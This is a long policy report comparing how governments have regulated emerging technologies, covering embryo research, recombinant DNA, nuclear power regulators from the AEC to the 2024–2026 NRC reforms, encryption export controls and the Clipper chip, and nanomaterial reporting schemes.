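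The delay gave supporters time to organise. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority with lay members. It visited clinics and applied the 14-day limit, so MPs could see roughly how a permanent system would work. Scientists campaigned with families affected by inherited diseases. Shortly before the decisive vote in April 1990, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for such a disease. The Commons voted 364 to 193 in favour of embryo research.

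The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. Keeping one past the limit carried up to ten years in prison. The licensing authority opened in 1991 and could inspect laboratories and revoke licences. It had the power over private firms, and the information about them, that NIH had lacked. The law required its chair to come from outside medicine and embryo research.

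The limit itself had little effect for 25 years, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for close to 14 days. In 2016 scientists in Cambridge, England, kept embryos alive for 13 days and then ended the experiment to stay within the law, which is good evidence that the limit had begun to affect research.

Since 1990, Parliament has widened the permitted purposes of research, notably to include work on stem cells, but has kept the 14-day limit. In late 2024 the authority proposed extending the limit to 28 days. Only Parliament can make that change, and until it does, the 14-day limit binds every laboratory in the country.

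### Which to choose

Guidelines are the better choice when officials need rules quickly, most developers depend on one funder, and knowledge of the hazard is changing. NIH had interim rules the day after Asilomar, and GMAG reviewed proposals for twenty months before anyone had to submit them. A statute becomes more attractive as more of the work is done without the funder's money. In Greater Boston, commercial uses soon accounted for at least 95% of recombinant DNA work, according to Scheffler, so rules tied to grants would have covered almost none of it.

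An official relying on guidelines should worry if journalists discover breaches before the agency does, or if everyone agrees that a rule is obsolete but nobody can change it. It is a bad sign if a bill's penalties and procedures keep growing even though nobody disputes its safety standards. After a law passes, it is worth checking occasionally that the committee it created still has enough members to meet.

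Officials can often combine guidelines and law by legally requiring compliance and leaving the technical standards in the guidelines. Cambridge did this in 1977, and Zimmerman's bill would have done it nationally. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the ordinance, shows how to keep such a law current without letting NIH weaken it. NIH's amendments take effect in the city unless the health commissioner objects within sixty days. If NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last version stays in force.

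Parliament, by contrast, wrote the 14-day limit into the Act. This makes sense for a moral compromise, since opponents of embryo research would have had little reason to trust a limit that the licensing authority could raise by itself. Writing containment rules into law would have been a poor way to regulate recombinant DNA, because the appropriate containment changed within three years.

The best time to introduce a bill depends on who would win the vote. Supporters of a federal law on recombinant DNA needed to introduce a short bill early, while Congress was still worried. Those who supported embryo research needed to wait, and they could do so because ministers could point to the voluntary authority when critics said nobody was in control.

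## Separating the regulator from the promoter: nuclear power

From 1954 no American company could build or run a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). But Congress had also told the AEC to get reactors built, so it was regulating work that it wanted to succeed, as NIH did with recombinant DNA.

A nuclear power station uses heat from a fission chain reaction to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. The last barrier to its escape is usually the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor.

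### One commission with two jobs

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run a government monopoly focused mostly on weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into the industry. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the NRC's own history, explains that Congress was less worried about electricity supplies than about falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain. The AEC now had to make weapons, promote commercial reactors and protect the public from them.

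In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design meant to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, found "insufficient information" to be sure it could run there safely. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners voted three to one in August to grant the permit. Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitted they would not ordinarily do this but said waiting might delay a very important programme.

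Under the permit, the company had to settle the safety questions before it could operate the plant. This was a reasonable way to handle an immature technology, but refusing a licence is much harder once a company has paid to build the plant. In 1966 two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies melted, without releasing radiation outside the plant.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC, asked his staff whether to split the agency. They advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson instead proposed to write the advisory committee into law, publish its reports and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three measures, so he attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act provided $500 million of government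 accident insurance on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer. General Electric had threatened to stop work on a reactor without the government insurance.

### How the AEC handled bad news

In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study which estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When Brookhaven scientists revised the study in 1964–65 for larger reactors, their worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths. Both figures assumed that the safety systems failed, and neither came with a reliable probability. The AEC did not release the revision until 1973, when critics threatened to sue.

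In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps in water if a pipe breaks. Nobody had tested such a system under realistic conditions. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but it diverted money from the project to fast breeder reactors despite complaints from its own regulatory staff.

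In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested a small model of a power reactor, with an electrically heated core nine inches long instead of the usual 144. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a full-size reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail, but it cast doubt on the calculations the Atomic Energy Commission relied on to show that they would work.

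The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its overseers in Congress. It was seeking President Richard Nixon's support for the breeder programme, and utilities were demanding faster licences. In June 1971 it issued interim cooling standards, hoping to settle the matter quietly. But the news got out, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier, attacked the standards as vague.

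The public hearings that followed began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Some of the AEC's own experts publicly disagreed about the standards. The final rule made a few small but important changes, while the hearings further damaged the AEC's credibility.

The AEC's regulation was more than token. Its staff imposed requirements that the industry opposed, and the interim standards forced some plants to run at lower power. The AEC had authority, and it could investigate emergency cooling itself. But the officials who received bad news also had an interest in protecting the nuclear programme from it.

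### The split of 1974

By the early 1970s, people on both sides of the nuclear debate saw advantages in a separate regulator. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Utilities wanted quicker decisions, since the AEC's regulatory staff had not kept up with its work. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection caseload had grown by about 600%, but the staff had grown by only 50%. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing, presumably to speed it up.

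President Gerald Ford signed the law in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). A second new agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over promoting nuclear power. The NRC's commissioners now had final authority over safety, but they inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and its backlog.

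### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The control panel did not make this clear. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut it to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. At the time, though, even the NRC's chairman feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and about 144,000 people left the area.

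President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it reported that the NRC still had "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top" (quoted in Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026). It also criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety.

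The NRC had prepared mainly for large pipe breaks and paid little attention to small faults or human error. In September 1977, the kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged. The NRC knew about the incident, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from it.

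After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five and strengthened the chairman. The NRC suspended new operating licences until February 1980, then stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, toughened operator training and opened an office to study faults at working reactors. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. The NRC had been legally separate from the promotion of nuclear power before the accident, but its habits changed only afterwards, over several years.

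### INPO: inspection by the industry itself

The Kemeny Commission also told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and employees of other utilities spends a couple of weeks at each plant watching people work. The team then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but announces them at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives.

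INPO has no legal power to enforce its recommendations. Firms follow them partly because a serious accident at any plant could close them all, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The industry's mutual insurer also requires membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

The NRC's presence matters too, because peer pressure on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania seems to have worked much better after the NRC shut it down. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. The NRC closed it in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that senior management was at fault, and the company's two top executives soon left.

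American reactors ran a little over 60% of the time in the 1980s and more than 90% by the early 2000s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, though better plant management and changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make its share hard to estimate. INPO's methods suit an industry with few firms and a shared reputation. Because it keeps its grades secret, outsiders cannot use them in place of public inspection reports.

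### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's reactor inspectors worked for the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, and some later took jobs in the power industry.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of its backup generators. Three cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

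The Japanese parliament set up an independent inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former government science adviser. Its report of July 2012 called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but did not order any. In the 1990s, another government safety body had considered whether plants needed protection against a long power cut, and had asked the utilities to supply reasons why such protection was unnecessary. The inquiry called this relationship regulatory capture, and attributed it partly to the companies' greater expertise.

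In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the company had planned for less than 6. Managers asked for more research, and TEPCO gave the figure to the nuclear regulator, NISA, only four days before the 2011 disaster. Japanese courts later acquitted TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, partly because they doubted that the forecast behind the calculation was reliable enough to justify closing the plant. A regulator could have demanded cheaper precautions, such as waterproof rooms for the generators, on less certain evidence.

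In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law restricts its staff from moving back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. Every reactor had to meet new standards before restarting, and none ran for almost two years from September 2013. In November 2024 the authority rejected a reactor for the first time under the new standards, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the unit at Tsuruga. Utilities complain that its reviews take too long, and some have lasted more than a decade.

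### Did the NRC stop construction?

American critics make the same complaint about the NRC. They argue that people blame a regulator for an accident but never for the air pollution from a coal plant that runs because nobody built a reactor. An agency with those incentives, they say, will keep adding precautions even when the delay causes more deaths than the precautions prevent. The argument is serious because coal has killed far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity.

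Licensing did slow, but the delays began under the AEC, so separation did not cause them. Walker and Wellock put the average wait for a construction permit at about one year in 1965 and over 18 months in 1970, while Longstreth and colleagues give 37 months for 1970. In 1971 a federal court added to the delays by requiring the AEC to review each plant's environmental effects properly.

Construction also took longer. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the time from construction permit to operating licence was six years for Unit 1 and thirteen for Unit 2, which got its permit in 1974.

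In a 2016 study of 349 reactors in seven countries, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that American construction costs had nearly tripled even among reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Costs rose much further for American reactors still under construction at the time. South Korean costs fell, which suggests that rising costs are not inherent in the technology. Jonathan Koomey and two colleagues replied that the study left out interest and so understated the cost of delay.

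Safety rules explain only part of the increase. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision. Regulation may still have caused some of these expenses, since new rules can force engineers to redesign a half-built plant and supervisors to document the changes.

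The NRC probably made reactors considerably more expensive, especially by changing requirements during construction, but it was not the only reason that companies stopped building them. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, as growth in demand slowed. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC allowed more than 40 reactors to begin full-power operation. By 2010, companies hoping for a nuclear revival had applied to build 28 more. The NRC later licensed 14 large reactors, but utilities completed only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, largely because cheap shale gas and weak demand had made the others unattractive.

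The NRC was not always cautious, either. In late 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

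In the 1990s Congress had already heard complaints that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was too harsh and that it was too lenient. In a 1994 survey commissioned by utilities, 41% of plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for not agreeing to its requests. Three years later congressional auditors found that the agency was tolerating declining performance at some plants. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it reformed. From 2000 the NRC graded problems by their importance to safety and based its response on the grade. Both the industry and a prominent critic praised the change.

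### The American reforms of 2024–2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 passed with large majorities from both parties. It cut fees for applicants with new designs and required the NRC to adopt a mission statement under which it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The statement the NRC adopted in January 2025 commits it to protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of the technology.

President Donald Trump went much further in May 2025. In Executive Order 14300, he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and told it to rewrite its rules. According to the American Nuclear Society, proposed rules were due in nine months and final ones in eighteen. In June he became the first president to remove a sitting NRC commissioner when he dismissed Christopher Hanson. A separate order requires the NRC to send its rules to the White House for review, which has stopped it from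 publishing early drafts for comment.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing system (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). By early September it had proposed nearly all the rules the order called for, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. But the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to run "well into next year" (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The order's deadline for final rules passed in November 2026.

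Three changes that the NRC made final in the autumn of 2026 show what is at stake:

- Applicants may use test data from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War. They must still prove that they meet the NRC's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
- Most contested licensing hearings should finish in about a year, and the simplest in six months, as Newsroom America reported.
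- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts the AEC overrode in 1956, will concentrate on novel designs and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

There is a good case for the last change. The committee used to review every application, even for familiar designs, and under the new rule it would still have examined the Detroit reactor because the design was highly unusual. Using demonstration data is riskier because the Department of Energy both promotes and authorises these reactors, as the AEC once did. The risk depends largely on how hard the NRC questions the department's results.

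Reviews have become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. That review began in 2024, before Trump's order, so the order cannot fully explain its speed. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour many of the reforms, warn that arbitrary deadlines and a loss of visible independence could reduce public support for the industry. Hanson's dismissal seems the most serious threat to that independence, because other commissioners now have reason to fear for their jobs if they refuse an application the White House favours.

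### Signs of a captured, obstructive or effective regulator

The signs in the table are more useful when several of them point the same way, because a regulator can draw complaints from industry without being independent, or give quick approvals without being captured.

| What to check | Captured | Obstructive | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Approves despite unanswered objections from its own experts | Asks for more information and rarely decides | Approves, refuses or sets conditions, and publishes its reasons |
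| Bad news | Hides it, or leaves the company to study it | Treats minor and serious faults alike | Warns other plants and orders repairs by a fixed date |
| New rules | Waits for the industry to agree | Changes requirements for half-built plants without showing much benefit | Estimates the risk removed and the cost |
| Timetable | Set by the promoter, whatever the reviewers find | Unpredictable even for familiar designs | Predictable, with more time for novel designs |
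| Staff who object | Lose influence or their jobs | Can delay a project indefinitely | Get a written answer |

An outsider with little time could judge a regulator by choosing one serious warning and finding out when the regulator learned of it, what it ordered and when the plants complied. NISA knew about the danger of flooding at Fukushima for about five years and ordered nothing. The AEC responded much better to the Idaho tests, setting new cooling standards within months, although it hid the tests. An outsider can also identify an obstructive regulator this way, if the order took years to write or dealt with a fault that could hardly have hurt anyone.

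## Obtaining information and compliance from private developers: encryption and nanomaterials

American officials trying to control encryption from the 1970s to 2000, and British and American officials trying to find out from 2006 which nanomaterials companies were making, depended on people who already had the technology and had little reason to cooperate. A mathematician can publish a new way of encrypting messages without asking anyone, and a small firm can sell a powder of extremely fine particles before any official knows it exists. Nuclear regulators have more control because they can refuse a licence before construction starts, and a reactor is too big to build in secret.

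### Public-key cryptography and the NSA

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s the sender and receiver had to share a secret key in advance, often by courier. This suited armies and embassies, and few others wanted encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key and a mathematically related private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it, so people who have never met can communicate securely. Three researchers at MIT soon found a practical method, known as RSA after their initials.

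The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, feared that its targets would start using such methods. Vermeer recounts that the agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE, a society of engineers, that a forthcoming symposium might break arms export rules. He said he was writing as a private citizen, though Vermeer attributes the warning to the agency. The press portrayed the NSA as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

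In 1979 the NSA tried discussing the problem in public. Its talks with universities led to a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes but could not forbid publication. The system resembled the one Gregory Breit had organised for fission papers in 1940, but the country was not at war, so scientists had less reason to comply, and the most important ideas were already in print. Secrecy would probably not have delayed the spread of those ideas for long. British government cryptographers had found the same methods by 1974 and kept them secret, and the Americans rediscovered them within a few years.

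### Export controls and the government's case

The government's real power was over exports, because American law treated encryption products as munitions and companies needed a licence to sell them abroad. From 1992, mass-market software could get quick approval if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations. A 56-bit key, the American standard for banks at the time, would have taken 65,536 times as much work.

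Officials had a better case for restricting encryption than their critics usually acknowledged. The NSA gathered much of its intelligence by reading foreign messages, and police used court-ordered wiretaps against kidnappers and organised crime. Most criminals and many foreign officials will not bother to install special software, but they will use whatever comes with their telephone. The government could therefore preserve much of this access by keeping strong encryption out of ordinary products, even if determined people found it elsewhere.

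### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration proposed a compromise. Telephones would contain the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to provide strong encryption while letting police listen with a court order. It relied on key escrow, meaning that someone else keeps a copy of the key:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. Two government agencies each held one component of that key, and neither component was any use alone.
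2. When two people made a call, their telephones agreed on a new key for that call.
3. The chip encrypted the call's key with its own secret key. It added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a number for detecting false data, and encrypted the whole package with a key common to all Clipper chips.
4. The chip sent this package with the call. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything unless the checksum was right.
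5. Police who had recorded the call could open the package with the common key and read the serial number. With a court order they could get both components from the agencies, rebuild the chip's key, recover the call's key and listen.

In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the fourth step. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a package of random data had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze's computer could test a package about every 38 milliseconds, so it would find one that passed in about 42 minutes on average. The caller could then use strong encryption while sending a package that was useless to the police.

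Few people would wait 42 minutes to make a call, and anyone who wanted to avoid Clipper could buy something else. The flaw mattered more because the government had kept the encryption method secret and asked the public to trust its designers.

Firms already had other reasons to refuse. Foreign customers were unlikely to want a telephone whose keys the US government held. Clipper also required a special chip, while software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost. When the government asked for comments on making Clipper a federal standard, more than 300 people and organisations replied, and only two were in favour. The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994, on a voluntary basis, and ordered several thousand Clipper telephones to create a market. Hardly anyone else bought them, and by 1996 the administration had given up on the chip.

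### Why the controls gave way

Encryption software can be copied endlessly, so officials had no physical supply to restrict. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1995 MIT's publisher printed the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan. The next year a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech, which put the legal basis of the export controls in doubt.

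Congress had much more success with telephone companies. In 1994 it required them to keep their networks open to court-ordered wiretaps and authorised $500 million towards the cost. The companies were few, already regulated and unable to move their networks overseas. But the law did not require them to decrypt messages that customers had encrypted themselves.

The export rules also left foreign suppliers free to sell what American companies could not. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Meanwhile banks, hospitals and online shops had begun to need encryption, so the controls hurt a growing American industry. American suppliers had to maintain a weak version for export alongside a strong one, or sell everyone the weak one. Vermeer finds some evidence that they lost market share.

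People outside government also disagreed that the danger of encryption outweighed the benefit. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had received classified briefings, so officials could not easily reply that it had not seen the secret evidence.

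At the end of 1996 the administration moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. It also allowed exports of 56-bit products by companies that promised to build in a way to recover keys. The FBI wanted Congress to require the same of products sold at home, but a House committee rejected the idea in 1997. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the remaining restrictions on retail products, which could then usually be exported after a single technical review.

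Vermeer calls the episode a "cautionary tale" and attributes the early success to the agreement with universities and the later failure to the collapse of that agreement. This is only part of the explanation, because agreement was easy while few people outside universities wanted encryption, and consultation would not have persuaded an American company to accept losing sales to a foreign one.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users could still get it. If the aim was to keep it out of ordinary products, the controls may have gained the NSA several years, but slow computers and customers' lack of interest also contributed to the delay. The controls also left security weaknesses. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using weak, export-grade keys from the 1990s, because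 programmers had never removed the option.

By the four tests, the export controls were certainly not token, since companies weakened their products to comply. The government had the NSA's expertise and learned about products from licence applications, but it had no authority over foreign suppliers or Americans who used encryption at home. Clipper was close to token, because it changed little except what the government bought.

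### The nanomaterial reporting schemes

Unlike the NSA, which knew what it wanted to control, officials concerned about nanomaterials did not know who was making them. These materials consist of particles with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and manufacturers use them in sunscreen, paint, textiles and food. Particles this small can pass through biological barriers and may be toxic in ways that larger particles of the same substance are not.

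In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that British regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until scientists knew more. The government decided to begin by asking companies for information. Most respondents to a consultation by Defra, the environment department, supported a voluntary scheme, but civil society groups thought it too weak a precaution (Defra 2009). The two academies supported it provided it did not delay research into the hazards.

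The scheme opened in September 2006 for two years. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* reported that the minister, Lord Rooker, thought it "critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved". *Few Submissions Made Under UK’s Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported that six submissions had arrived by April 2007 and that Defra believed more were on the way. A year later the total was nine, with no new submissions in the latest quarter. It eventually reached eleven, two of them from universities.

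Defra did not know how many companies should have taken part in the British scheme, so nobody can calculate a reliable participation rate. In the scheme's last summer, Defra was still paying for a telephone survey to learn more about these companies, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008).

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried harder. It contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, presented at over 30 meetings, and opened its own voluntary scheme in January 2008. Companies could report what they already knew about their materials, or join a second programme to produce new test data. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) shows that by December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to join the testing programme.

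### What a participation rate can tell a regulator

EPA also estimated how many nanomaterials were on the market, so one can calculate several participation rates from its figures. If a chemical came in 10-nanometre and 20-nanometre particles, EPA counted two materials but one chemical.

| What to count | Reported | Estimated total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and associations, compared with those EPA contacted | 29 | More than 161 | Less than about 18% |
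| Chemicals sold commercially in nanoscale form | 28 | 91 | 31% |
| The same, counting only reports of commercial production | 15 | 91 | 16% |
| Individual nanomaterials | 123 | 1,332 | 9% |

The last rate fits EPA's estimate that about 90% of the materials likely to be on sale went unreported. All the rates are approximate. Some of the 29 participants may not have been among those EPA contacted. The total of 1,332 comes from a commercial catalogue that mixed research materials with commercial ones and included foreign suppliers. The 123 reported materials included some that EPA had excluded from that total. The 91 chemicals come partly from a list of consumer products whose makers advertised nanomaterials. That list missed companies that used them without advertising it.

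Even so, all four rates are too low for EPA to have used the scheme as an inventory of the market. They do not indicate whether the materials missing from it were dangerous.

Companies decided for themselves whether to join EPA's scheme, and those with worrying results had the most reason to stay away. A small sample could still have been informative if it had been random. If EPA had chosen 123 materials at random, tested each one properly and found none harmful, it could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 2.4% of all the materials were harmful, because 0.976^123 is about 0.05. Very few of the submissions EPA received included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. A regulator running such a scheme should therefore look closely at who has not joined and which questions the participants left blank.

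Midway through the programme, EPA considered it successful because it had shown how companies handled the materials and identified several makers of carbon nanotubes and similar materials that had not filed legally required notices. Critics at the Environmental Defense Fund emphasised the lack of safety data and the amount of information that companies had marked confidential, in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data*. EPA's own figures mostly support the critics, but its follow-up with companies makes the scheme a little more than token. There is no comparable sign that the British scheme changed what any company did.

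### What compulsion obtained

EPA already had better information about nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals, because companies had to notify it before making them. Companies notified it of over 160 such materials between January 2005 and 2015, according to EPA (2015). EPA could require protective equipment, restrict uses or demand tests. But a nanoscale version of a chemical already on EPA's list, such as titanium dioxide, did not count as new, even if it behaved differently.

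To close this gap, EPA issued a rule in January 2017 requiring companies to report once on each such material, including how much they made, how people might be exposed and any safety studies they had. EPA had first said it would consider compulsory reporting eight years earlier, and the Environmental Defense Fund (2017) blamed the delay on opposition from industry and other parts of the government. The current rule still exempts small manufacturers (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations).

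Since 2013, France has required annual declarations from anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year. In the first round, more than 930 companies and other bodies filed 3,409 declarations, according to *1er recensement des nanoparticules* in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. In the 2024 round, 1,096 French organisations took part and declarations totalled 8,585, covering about 300,000 tonnes, according to the *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) from ANSES, the national health and safety agency that manages the register. The 8,585 declarations are not directly comparable with EPA's 123 materials, because several companies may declare the same substance as it moves along a supply chain. The French declarations covered 419 chemical names. The number of companies is a better basis for comparison, and Britain's voluntary scheme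 attracted nine submissions from industry in two years.

Companies obeyed the French law but often did not provide useful data. ANSES's *Nanomaterials* (2020) examined 52,000 declarations from the first five years and found that 90% of the data on properties such as particle size and surface area were unusable. Only 10% of the declarations described the material's use correctly. ANSES blamed this partly on concessions that officials had made at the start to help companies file. ANSES's *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle* (2025) reports that, after more checks and better forms, the register now largely meets its aim of tracing substances but still provides only partial information on how people use them and who is exposed.

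The definition of a nanomaterial matters as much as the forms. In 2022 the European Commission recommended a new definition that covers clumped particles only if the particles inside are "identifiable". ANSES warns that if France adopted it, companies could argue that silica no longer counts as a nanomaterial.

Two scholars writing in The Conversation are much more positive about how governments handled nanotechnology. They say early consultation with scientists, activists and the public led to partnerships and international standards that helped the technology flourish. One of them, Andrew Maynard, helped lead the American work on nanotechnology's risks, so he knows the history well but is not a neutral judge. Consultation may have prevented a public backlash, but EPA did not learn from it which materials were on sale.

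### Choosing a method

The table sets out four ways to influence developers who already have a technology, with the leverage each requires.

| Method | Leverage it needs | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary scheme | A believable threat of compulsion, or a benefit for those who join | Companies promise submissions that never arrive |
| Duty to report | Legal power, a clear definition and staff to check the entries | Many companies file, but leave out or garble the important details |
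| Purchasing power | A large share of the market, or a product other customers also want | Only government departments buy the approved product |
| Export control | Goods that are hard to copy, and few suppliers abroad | Foreign firms sell what domestic firms cannot |

Purchasing power worked well for an earlier encryption standard. In 1977 the government adopted the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard for its own unclassified data, and banks followed because they wanted a method with official approval. The NSA had influenced the design, including the short key, so the agency affected private security without forcing anyone to buy a product that used it. The government was also a large customer for Clipper, but Clipper's main added feature benefited the police rather than the buyer.

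When a government mainly lacks information, requiring companies to report is usually the best choice, and it can be much less burdensome than requiring a licence. Officials can reasonably test the questions in a voluntary scheme first, provided they announce when compulsory reporting will begin. EPA set no such date, so a company that ignored its voluntary scheme in 2008 could withhold its data for most of the next decade.

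## Extending control across borders: atomic weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer

A government can refuse a licence to a company on its own soil, but it cannot impose controls on another government in the same way. Rival countries have to agree to be controlled, and each needs some reason to think the others will comply. Verification, which means checking by inspection or measurement that countries are doing what they promised, can provide one. Negotiators failed to agree on verification for atomic weapons between 1946 and 1949, and the 1972 treaty on biological weapons did not include it. For the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, scientists could do much of the verification by sampling the air.

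### Bohr's appeals

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the Allied bomb project. He expected other countries to build the weapon too, and wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on controlling it. He proposed this to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that Bohr warned Roosevelt of an arms race in his memorandum but did not explain how anyone would check compliance or control the raw materials.

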